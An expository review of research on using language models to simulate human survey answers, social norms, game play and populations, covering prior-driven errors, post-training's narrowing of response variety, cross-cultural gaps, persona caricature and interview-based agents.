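Osk Brandling's birthday was impossible to work out because birthdays follow no pattern. Behaviour in a lift does follow one, and people have described it in novels, complaints, jokes and etiquette columns. These texts may not share a single sentence, but a model that learns what they have in common (the ride is short, people stand, there isn't much room) will predict all of them better, without having to memorise any particular lift ride. The small changes each text makes to the model's weights therefore presumably reinforce one another.

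Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, ran a test suited to this kind of learning. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. Some are common, like reading on a bus, while others, like doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift, have probably seldom been written about. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of the behaviour in 50 scenarios, from 0 to 9, then prompted GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the averages and were closer to them overall than any single participant's ratings. In a repeat with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

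The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated everyone's. A man who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may know that most people disapprove. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already partly an estimate of what others think. That seems fair, but the two tasks are still different. Their result is good evidence that models can identify a consensus, but weaker evidence that they can do so better than people.

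Both this study and the survey experiments also test how well models predict averages, which is easier than predicting individuals. The 70 experiments had about 1,700 participants each. A model can predict the average for such a group without identifying the unusual members, as long as its errors about individuals roughly cancel out.

### The pull towards probable answers

The regularities that help a model with typical behaviour work against it when the right answer is unusual. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, express this with Bayes' rule. A model continuing a text needs the most probable output given the input, and

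*P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)*.

The first factor on the right is the fit, or how likely this input would be if that output were correct. The second is the prior, or how likely the output is before one considers the input. McCoy and colleagues argue that anything good at next-word prediction should behave roughly as if it computed these two quantities, though they do not claim that a model actually does so.

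Take a simulated tenant whose landlord has raised the rent. The model has to choose between having her pay and having her join a rent strike. In its training text, tenants in this position pay 50 times for every time they strike. Her persona mentions that she used to organise for a union, a detail five times as common among strikers as among payers. The odds of a strike are then

*(1 ÷ 50) × 5 = 1 ÷ 10*,

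or a probability of about 9%. The detail would have to be 50 times as common among strikers before a strike became an even bet.

This arithmetic is correct, and a sociologist with the same information should reason in the same way. But the prior comes from text and may not fit this particular estate. If tenants here strike once for every five times they pay, the same detail raises the probability that she strikes to 50%, while a simulation using the prior from the text gives 9%. Even a correct prior can lead to a wrong result if the software always takes the most probable output. If the prior from the text were correct, about 91 in a thousand tenants like her should strike. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would give roughly that number, but always taking the most likely action would give none.

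A prior should have no influence when the input determines the answer, and McCoy and colleagues tested this with ciphers. One of them, rot-13, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one message fits any given string of letters, so the fit should be zero for all others. But a neural network estimates the fit imperfectly and gives several messages a nonzero fit, so the prior affects which one it produces.

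GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, taken from a news site, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes tended to produce more familiar text. For example, one message began "Sorry, Annathon writes", and GPT-4 decoded the name as "Annabeth". Rare tasks caused similar errors. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for models, not impossible.

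These results come from older models, and the next generation did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. On the original tests, it handled rare tasks about as well as common ones. A difference returned on harder tests, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with the letter i. The model also tended to generate more reasoning text when the answer was unlikely, so some of the extra difficulty remained even where it didn't show in the accuracy scores.

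No one seems to have published a rerun of the ciphers on current models, but related tests suggest that reasoning reduces the effect without always removing it. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) measured how well models understand nested sentences about plausible and implausible events. With reasoning switched on, Claude's accuracy on hard questions about deeply nested sentences rose from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible events and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones, which closed the gap. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models did much better on standard probability exercises than on counterintuitive ones, although many of the latter need only elementary methods. Explicit reasoning generally helped on these tests too.

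A model can also avoid this problem completely on ciphers by writing and running a short program, which shifts letters equally well whatever they spell. Nobody has a program that computes whether a tenant will strike, so a model simulating her has to rely on its own estimate. More reasoning might lead the model to give her union work its proper weight, but it would still need a prior.

### What post-training does to the range of responses

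So far the pull comes from pre-training, because it depends on how often things appear in text. Post-training changes the probabilities again, for a different reason. Developers commonly reward the responses that human raters prefer, and add a penalty for straying too far from the pre-trained model. The best solution to this problem has a known form, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) discuss in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*:

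*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)*,

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so a larger change.

When a man receives an insulting offer for his car, a pre-trained model might have him decline politely 60% of the time, argue 30% of the time and slam the door 10% of the time. Raters prefer to read polite replies, so the three responses earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 83%, 15% and 2%. The man is now about a fifth as likely to slam the door, although the model has received no new information about how people respond to such offers. With β = 0.5, the probability of slamming the door would fall to 0.3%.

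Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put agents in chatrooms, gave each a social role and a topic, and compared the conversations with human ones. They tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families. The agents were more positive than people, and consecutive messages were closer in meaning. The agents also stayed on whatever subject came up first. Once one mentioned a park, for example, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there, where people would have changed the subject. The reasoning models repeated themselves somewhat less than the others, but still more than people did.

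Bian and colleagues link the cheerfulness to post-training, because they found that two widely used collections of preference data favour positive and repetitive responses. But one of their most striking results has more to do with pre-training. When the models invented the roles themselves, they produced a population of office workers:

| Occupation | Share of world employment | Share of roles the models invented | Share of occupation mentions in Google Books |
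|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary work such as cleaning | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |

The invented roles resemble those in the books much more than they resemble world employment. World employment is a strict standard, though, because people who chat online in English don't represent the world's workers. The human conversations are also an imperfect standard. They come from datasets of strangers chatting for research, so they may be politer than other conversations, such as family arguments. If so, the real gap in tone is larger than Bian and colleagues measured.

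All eight models had been through some post-training, so the chatroom results can't show how the same model would have behaved without it. Shapira and colleagues made that comparison with 120 pairs of open models, each a pre-trained model and its post-trained version. They used the models to predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and in two repeated matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They then correlated the probabilities that each model gave to options such as "accept" with what people chose.

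Pre-trained models predicted better than post-trained ones in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Their advantage came from interactions where people already had a history with each other. In bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 to 32 on the first round but lost 82 to 4 on later ones. People often retaliate after a bad offer, and the post-trained models seem to have underestimated this. The pre-trained models kept their lead even when the prompt described a selfish or emotional player, and when it told the model to predict what a human would do.

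One-off decisions gave the opposite result. Post-trained models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on matrix games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. This may be why GPT-4, a post-trained model, did so well on the survey experiments, where each participant reads one message and answers, with no past interactions to react to. Agents in a simulated town share days of history, so success on survey experiments is weak evidence that their feuds and friendships will develop realistically.

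These results have two limitations. The people in the study played against language models, mostly without being told, and might have treated human opponents differently. The pairs also exclude closed models such as GPT and Claude, because their developers don't release the pre-trained versions. Among the open models, however, the pre-trained versions' advantage grew with model size, so there is no sign that scale alone removes it.

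Agreeableness and narrowness are separate faults, even though the same reward can cause both. A simulated population could be disagreeable and still give uniform answers. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study (Smith, 2026), found that simulated survey respondents portray some answers as nearly universal, which is a loss of range regardless of tone. Narrowness might also inflate predicted treatment effects. If a message persuades a third of real readers but nearly all simulated ones, the simulation will overstate the message's average effect.

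### Norms or frequencies

A model that rates singing in church correctly might be tracking what people approve of, what they usually do, or what they usually write. These mostly agree for ordinary behaviour, so a high score doesn't show which one the model is tracking. Strimling and colleagues distinguish predicting the consensus from having a human-like understanding of it.

Counting exact phrases can't fully explain this, because a model that did only that would have almost no information about doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. It must combine what it has learned about jigsaws with what it has learned about lifts, but it might still be combining frequencies. GPT-4.5's largest error was for waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. Almost nobody objects to this or writes about it, so the low rating is what we would expect if the model treated rarely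 mentioned behaviour as slightly odd. Alternatively, the model may have assumed that the person was alone in the room, which would make waving strange. It also rated reading in church too low (2.73 against people's 6.43), perhaps because some raters thought of prayer books.

Shapira and colleagues interpret their results as a contrast between how people should act and how they do act, with post-training moving models towards the former. In one-off games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. This interpretation confuses what is strategically best with what is morally good. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which is the textbook answer but hardly what raters reward as good conduct. Shapira and colleagues also note that one-off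 games are common in training text. The post-trained models may therefore have been better at reproducing textbook answers, which would be another effect of frequency in the training text.

A better test would include common actions that people disapprove of and less common ones that they accept. Looking at a phone during a family dinner, for example, is common but many people dislike it, while returning a stranger's dropped coin is probably rarer and nobody minds it. Researchers could measure how often people do such things, have a second group rate how appropriate they are, and count how often each appears in an open training dataset, much as Kandpal and colleagues counted documents about Dante. The model would then rate how appropriate each action is and estimate how many people do it. If it only tracks frequency, its ratings and estimates will rise and fall together, and its ratings will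 be lower for harmless actions that nobody writes about.

A model could still have learned which behaviour people approve of without learning why. Pairs of nearly identical scenarios could test this. Talking in a cinema is rude because it disturbs other people, so it should become acceptable if the speaker has hired the whole cinema and everyone there has already seen the film. Changing the colour of the seats should make no difference. A model that has learned the reason would rate talking as more acceptable after the first change but not the second, roughly as people would. If it has mainly learned that talking in cinemas is usually described as rude, it would give a low rating in both cases.

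## Under-represented people and specialist settings

Suppose ten herders rate a proposed grazing quota from 1 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). They answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 9. Ten simulated herders answer 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Both groups average 5. But if everyone who answers 1 or 2 will ignore the quota, three of the real herders will go on grazing as before and none of the simulated ones will. The simulation gets average support right, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict how much grass will be left.

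### Measuring a whole spread of answers

Distributional match requires the two groups to agree in how many people give each answer. The usual measure of the mismatch is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, one sorts both sets of answers, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and averages the gaps. The herders' gaps are 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the distance is 22 ÷ 10 = 2.2 points. This is the least that the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to become the real ones. The general definition, which also covers groups of different sizes, is

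*W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx*,

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of each group that answer x or lower.

The deviation ratio is a simpler measure that covers only variety. It is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means every simulated person gives the same answer. For the herders, the standard deviation is 0.63 in the simulated answers and 3 in the real ones, so the ratio is 0.21.

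Neither measure depends on who gave which answer. If a simulation shuffled the real answers among the herders, the distance would be zero even though most individuals would have someone else's opinion. Accuracy about individuals therefore needs a separate test, and it can conflict with variety. Suppose six in ten herders would vote yes and nothing in their descriptions distinguishes them from the rest. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time. One that predicts "yes" for a random six in ten gets the shares right but is correct about individuals only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A developer who selects for accuracy would choose the first model.

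### Right effects and wrong spreads in operations management

Operations management studies how firms order stock, forecast demand and run supply chains. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, the tasks from nine laboratory experiments in this field, all of which independent teams had recently repeated with people. They checked whether the models' data supported the original conclusions and whether the full distributions of responses matched those from people.

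The larger models usually reproduced the experiments' conclusions. Qwen-72B did so for seven of the nine experiments and Qwen-7B for three. In one experiment, people forecast the next day's demand, and the researchers estimated how strongly each forecast reacted to the latest error. People overreacted in a stable market, where the ideal reaction was 0 and theirs was 0.59, and underreacted in an unstable market, where the ideal was 0.94 and theirs was 0.89. All 11 models made both mistakes, but GPT-4 reacted only about a third as strongly as people did, with values of 0.16 in the stable market and 0.33 in the unstable one.

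The models did worse at matching the spread of people's decisions. For Llama-70B, too much or too little variety accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments. When ordering stock of a high-profit product, people chose a wide range of quantities, while four strong models clustered on a few values. The experimental design may explain some of this, because every simulated participant received the same role and no personal description, so they could differ only through random sampling and their luck in the game.

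Zhang and colleagues also prompted Llama-70B to explain its reasoning before each decision. In one inventory experiment this brought the average order closer to people's, but across the nine experiments it did little to make the spread of decisions more like people's. Its explanations often cited uncertainty about the future as a reason to repeat the same order every round, whereas people tend to adjust their orders towards recent demand. Adjusting the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the output is), helped more consistently.

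The models did worst at reproducing human behaviour in the two experiments with four interacting agents. One experiment simulated a supply chain with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. People's orders swing less in this setting when everyone can see everyone's stock, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced this effect.

No model fully reproduced the other experiment, in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product of uncertain quality. Each purchase can lengthen the wait for those who follow. If some customers know the quality, a long wait suggests that the product is good, and a short wait suggests that it is bad, much as an empty restaurant suggests bad food. Qwen-32B responded correctly to long waits. Its uninformed customers accepted a three-week wait 1% of the time when nobody knew the quality, and 51% of the time when each customer had an even chance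 of knowing it. But they nearly always bought at the shortest wait, even when other customers might know the quality. GPT-4's purchases at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 12% once informed customers might be present, but longer waits did not make it more likely to buy.

These models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues left reasoning modes off, so current models may handle the queue better. The human participants were also only playing managers in a laboratory, so even a perfect match with them would not show that a model can stand in for a professional buyer.

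### Which countries keep their variety

Early survey comparisons mostly looked at whose opinions a model's answers resembled. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that answers to cross-national questions were closest to opinion in places such as the United States and some European and South American countries. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models tuned on human feedback leaned left of American demographic groups and poorly reflected people aged 65 and over. Ziaei (2026) cites both studies in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* and also measures variety within each country.

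Ziaei used 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from twelve countries. Each model received about 60 words on a respondent, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and how traditional the person was, and predicted that person's answer. Five of the countries were "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and seven were not. For most of the post-trained models, the average error was about the same in both groups. However, the deviation ratio was between 0.20 and 0.43 lower in the non-WEIRD countries for every post-trained model outside the Qwen 3.5 family. Within that family, the gap was at most 0.08.

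The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama, that Ziaei had trained further on other questions from the same survey:

| Country | Accuracy | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |

This model's accuracy is higher for Nigerians than for the British, but its answers for the 660 Nigerians were nearly identical. Giving every respondent the most common answer in their country would have scored 63.2% overall, higher than any of the models, even though the answers within each country would not have varied at all.

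One survey question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where the question was used, and GPT-4o's answers didn't vary either. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of nearly 3. A charity that used the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that nobody needed persuading.

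The study has only six test questions, and all the prompts were in English, although many respondents had answered in other languages.

### When a persona becomes a caricature

An obvious remedy is to describe each person in more detail, but how much this helps depends on how relevant the details are to the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that an attribute needs to correlate with the answer being predicted, just as it would in an ordinary statistical model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier showing that standard attributes such as gender, age and education explain only a small part of how people's judgements differ, which limits what any demographic prompt can achieve.

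*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from American respondents. Giving the models personas that combined several attributes did not clearly improve the overall match between their answers and the respondents' answers, and in many cases made it significantly worse. The match hardly changed for most questions. It worsened mainly on a few questions and for under-represented subgroups.

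Personas can also replace flattening, where members of a group differ too little, with caricature, where groups differ too much from each other. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 60% of one party's voters and 40% of the other's support a new road. A simulation in which 95% of the first and 5% of the second support it would still match the overall split exactly, with half the population in favour. Only a comparison within each party would reveal that the simulation has widened the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 90.

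Stronger prompting could plausibly make simulated members of a group too alike. People tend to mention someone's group when it seems relevant, so in text a label such as "conservative" appears disproportionately often beside typically conservative opinions. A prompt that stresses the label makes those opinions more probable for everyone given that label. The model then fails to represent the conservative who likes trains and wants higher taxes, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes her from other conservatives.

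The best measurements of caricature come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 American adults. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt contained only demographic details, simulated people's attitudes correlated with their political ideology at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.26 for the real people. A single underlying dimension accounted for 43% of the variation in simulated attitudes and 14% of the variation in real ones.

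Giving the model a paragraph that participants had written about themselves did not solve the problem. The model's answers agreed with a simulation based on a few demographic facts more often than with the participant's own answers, by 15.6 percentage points. These comparisons changed the content of the prompt, not how heavily it stressed a label, so they support the explanation above but do not test it directly.

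### Other languages and other customs

Differences between languages are easier to see when simulated social media users write their own replies than when they choose from an opinion survey's fixed list of answers. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tried to reproduce the political posts and replies of real users of X in English and German. They either prompted a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with examples of a user's past replies or fine-tuned it (trained it further) on such replies, and compared the results.

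BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how many word sequences a generated reply shares with the real one. Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score from 0.019 to 0.239 in English but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. A separate program that predicted whether a user would reply to a given post scored 0.97 out of 1 in English and 0.70 in German.

The comparison between English and German doesn't isolate the effect of language. Before filtering, the researchers had 17.8 million English replies and only 185,000 German ones, and some of their measuring tools worked poorly in German. They also kept only the most active users, who are unlikely to write like everyone else. Results might be worse for languages with less text than German, but this comparison doesn't establish that. The researchers' recommendation to validate a simulation in the same setting where it will be used applies whatever caused the gap.

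It is harder to score how well an agent follows customs than how well it uses language. *LIVECULTUREBENCH* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town of 1,000 residents drawn from census figures for Melbourne. In each run, one resident had a day of errands to complete, and the others had instructions to tempt that resident into breaking the norms of the resident's own culture, for example by being loud in a quiet place. Another model judged each action, and its judgments of norm violations agreed well with human labels (an F1 score of 89%).

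The agents followed norms less well when they met people from several cultures rather than one, but completed about as many errands. Pham and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise completing the task over following norms. Models from the same family also favoured similar sets of cultures, such as British, German and Chinese, which the researchers attribute to shared pre-training.

A simulated population that obeyed every listed custom would score perfectly on this test but could still be unrealistic. The benchmark treats a norm as a rule for everyone of a given nationality, but real Greeks in Melbourne sometimes break Greek customs, and some may never have followed them. The benchmark does not measure how often real residents follow each norm, which would be a better standard.

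### Agents built from interviews

The strongest reply to all this is that a few demographic facts were never enough to simulate anyone. Park and colleagues therefore had an AI interviewer talk to each of their participants for about two hours, covering their life story, family, work and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then put different information about each person into the prompt and had the model predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, leaving out the questions to be predicted:

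| Information in the prompt, or comparison | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic details was thus barely better than ignoring who the person was. Interviews and surveys together closed most of the remaining gap to people's own consistency. They also roughly halved several distortions. The deviation ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.87, and the correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38. In the five experiments, the typical simulated effect was still 4.9 times too large, down from 8.2.

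The improvement did not extend to decisions about money. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, played for real stakes, the model's predictions had an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 when its prompt included interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players' choices were too close to the one that maximises earnings, however much the model had been told about the real people.

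*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found a similar limit for moral dilemmas. After an AI-led interview of about an hour, 46 adults chose what to do in 25 everyday scenarios that set one value or obligation against another. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their choices correctly from the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was correct for 40.7% of choices. In 85% of the errors the researchers examined, an auditing model found nothing in the transcript that would distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives.

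The difference probably has more to do with what the interviews contain than with the shorter interview's length. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Park's transcripts directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who talks about church every week reveals much more about her answers on religion than about whether she would report a friend for cheating. Su and colleagues suggest interviewing people about past decisions with the same structure as the ones to be predicted. The four fixed questions they tried as a step towards this did not help, and although their sample is small, it makes a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

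Agents built from interviews can also be more accurate for some groups than others. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park says that with interviews, models "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often". In the current version of the study, however, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was 3.6 percentage points with interviews alone and 1.8 with demographic details. Combining interviews with surveys narrowed the gaps by political ideology, education and income. All the participants were Americans interviewed in English, so the study cannot show whether the method works as well for people models have learned less about.

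Interviews are also expensive. This study paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Existing records are a cheaper source. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) infers written profiles from behavioural data and finds that they make the model's answers match groups' survey answers more closely. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds personas from real survey answers, for example from Moldova, and averages the model's probabilities over them. Averaging preserves minority opinions that would disappear, as the simulated rent strikers did, if the software always took the most likely answer.

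### Missing data, post-training or weak prompts

If the training data simply contain too little about Nigerians, a pre-trained model should already show the gap between countries. Ziaei could check this because the developers of Tulu 3 released the model at several stages of its training. The figures are average deviation ratios:

| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 1.22 |
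| After instruction tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned version, trained further on the survey | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The gap opened at the first stage of post-training, which is good evidence that post-training caused it in this model, but this does not rule out the training data as a contributing cause. The pre-trained model's answers varied too much everywhere, and it was right 50.3% of the time, less often than a rule that always gives each question's most common answer (52.6%). Random errors can produce varied answers without any knowledge of Nigeria. Post-training may also do the most damage where the model learned the least in pre-training, as Ziaei suggests, but the study did not measure how much text about each country the model was trained on.

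Sampling more randomly did not restore the variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the survey-trained model's answers and moved its deviation ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Rewarding a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for answers that were common among real respondents reduced its variety, cutting its deviation ratio from 0.73 to 0.21. This happened because, as in the herders' vote, always giving the most common answer earns the highest reward.

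Weak prompts also cause some of the loss. Park and colleagues recovered more than half of the missing variety among Americans by changing only the prompt. They also trained an open model on other participants' answers. This reduced the distortions further when they gave the model interviews and surveys, but helped much less when they gave it only demographic details. So training on survey answers need not reduce a population's variety if the descriptions contain enough to tell people apart.

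However, thin descriptions cannot fully explain the result for Nigeria. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guesses from the 60-word personas would keep about 31% of the real spread on average. The survey-trained model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, which suggests that it did not use differences that the personas contained.

Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a whole distribution of answers to the question about wife-beating and then sampled from it, the variety returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. An older study, *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), found a similar failure in web assistants. It used requests that broke a local norm, such as asking for a loudly ticking clock as a gift for new parents in China, where giving a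 clock suggests a death. On requests about discussion forums, GPT-4o pointed out the problem 57% of the time in ordinary question answering but only 8% of the time when it was operating a website, a drop that more text about local norms would not have fixed.

A single study that varied all three causes would settle more than these separate studies. Researchers could interview Nigerians and Americans in equal detail, then give the transcripts and short personas of the same people to a pre-trained model and its post-trained versions. If the pre-trained model still predicted Nigerians less accurately than Americans from full interviews, after adjusting for how consistent each group's own answers are, missing data would be the most likely cause. A gap that appeared only after post-training, or only with the short personas, would call for a different remedy.

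## Predicting how people behave under untried rules

Nobody has lived under the grazing quota in the herders' example, so no text records how people respond to it. A model's errors about the quota must have more to do with the difficulty of predicting people than with a general weakness with anything new, because in 2026 AI models proved long-open mathematical conjectures whose proofs were not in any training text.

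The wording of a new grazing quota doesn't determine how herders will respond to it. Some may cheat, some may misread the rule, and some may obey only because their neighbours do. A model can generate a thousand plausible predictions, but it has nothing to check them against until somebody imposes the quota. In mathematics, the definitions and axioms determine whether a proof is correct, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can check each line, so a model can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail. Better reasoning can even make a prediction about the herders worse, if the model works out their best response and then assumes that they will find it too.

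### A game whose solution is not what people do

The 11–20 money-request game, which the economists Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, shows the difference between solving a problem and predicting people. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 is safe. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Level-k theory classifies players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19 and a level-2 player for 18.

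The game-theoretic solution, a Nash equilibrium, is for both players to choose at random among requests that earn the same on average. On average, asking for x earns

*x + 20 × P(the other player asks for x + 1)*.

Asking for 20 always earns 20, so asking for 19 is equally good only if the other player asks for 20 with probability 5%. By the same reasoning, the other player must ask for 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%. The remaining 25% goes to 15, and lower requests earn less than 20 on average.

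A model can derive this solution and check it, as it would a proof. But the 108 students who played the game in the original experiment didn't follow it. Of these students, 32% asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19, 6% for 20 and only 1% for 15. Against them, the best request was 17, which earned 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels on average. The best request can't be worked out from the rules alone, because it depends on how many steps the students took.

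In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times, given only the rules. It asked for 19 in 87% of the games.

### Tuning prompts on one game and testing them on others

Manning and Horton wanted agents that could predict play in games with no human data. They wrote ten prompts, most of which describe how many steps ahead a player thinks, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". An optimisation program then found the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the students' choices. It gave 47% of the weight to that prompt, 34% to one for a player who ranges from level 0 to level 5, 11% to one for a player who picks low numbers at random, and most of the rest to one for a level-0 player.

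They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))*,

where P(x) is the share of people who chose x and Q(x) is the share of agents who did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is large when agents almost never make a choice that is common among people. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3.

Manning and Horton used deliberately meaningless prompts to show that a good fit to the tuning data proves little. They told each of ten agents to always pick a particular number. Mixed in the right proportions, these agents matched the students' choices perfectly, but they would pick the same numbers whatever the rules were. Another set of prompts named historical figures. The program put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, and the KL divergence was still 2.16.

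The real test therefore used two variants of the game from the original experiments. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. People ask for higher amounts in both variants than in the original game. The level-k mixture's choices diverged from people's by 0.15 and 0.28 respectively, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o without extra instructions. All the meaningless mixtures did worse than GPT-4o alone.

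Manning and Horton then designed four new games, three with numbers from 1 to 10 and one with numbers from 1 to 7. The agents played first, followed by 955 people recruited online. The level-k mixture's divergence was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o alone. In two games, the mixture also predicted the new participants' choices better than the original students' choices did. The students most often chose the equivalent of 7 in the basic game, while the new participants most often chose 8. Human data on a nearly identical rule can therefore be a poor guide when the people or the setting change.

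### A random sample from 883,320 games

For a larger test, Manning and Horton varied six features of the game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. This produced 883,320 games, nearly all of them new. In one, players choose a number from 7 to 22 and earn that number plus one. Both get two extra points if their numbers differ by more than four. GPT-4o may have learned about the original game in training, but it can't have memorised people's choices in games that nobody had played.

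The researchers drew 1,500 of the games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each, with a 1% chance of receiving their points in dollars. After exclusions, the analysis covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games. The agents used the same mixture of prompts as before, which relied on the choices of 108 students.

The score compares the probabilities that two models assigned to the choices people made. On average, the level-k agents assigned those choices 1.54 times the probability that the unprompted agents did. The ratio was 1.38 against the equilibrium and 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, an established formula that also assumes players reason to different depths. Because the games were a random sample, these averages should hold for the whole family of games, though not outside it.

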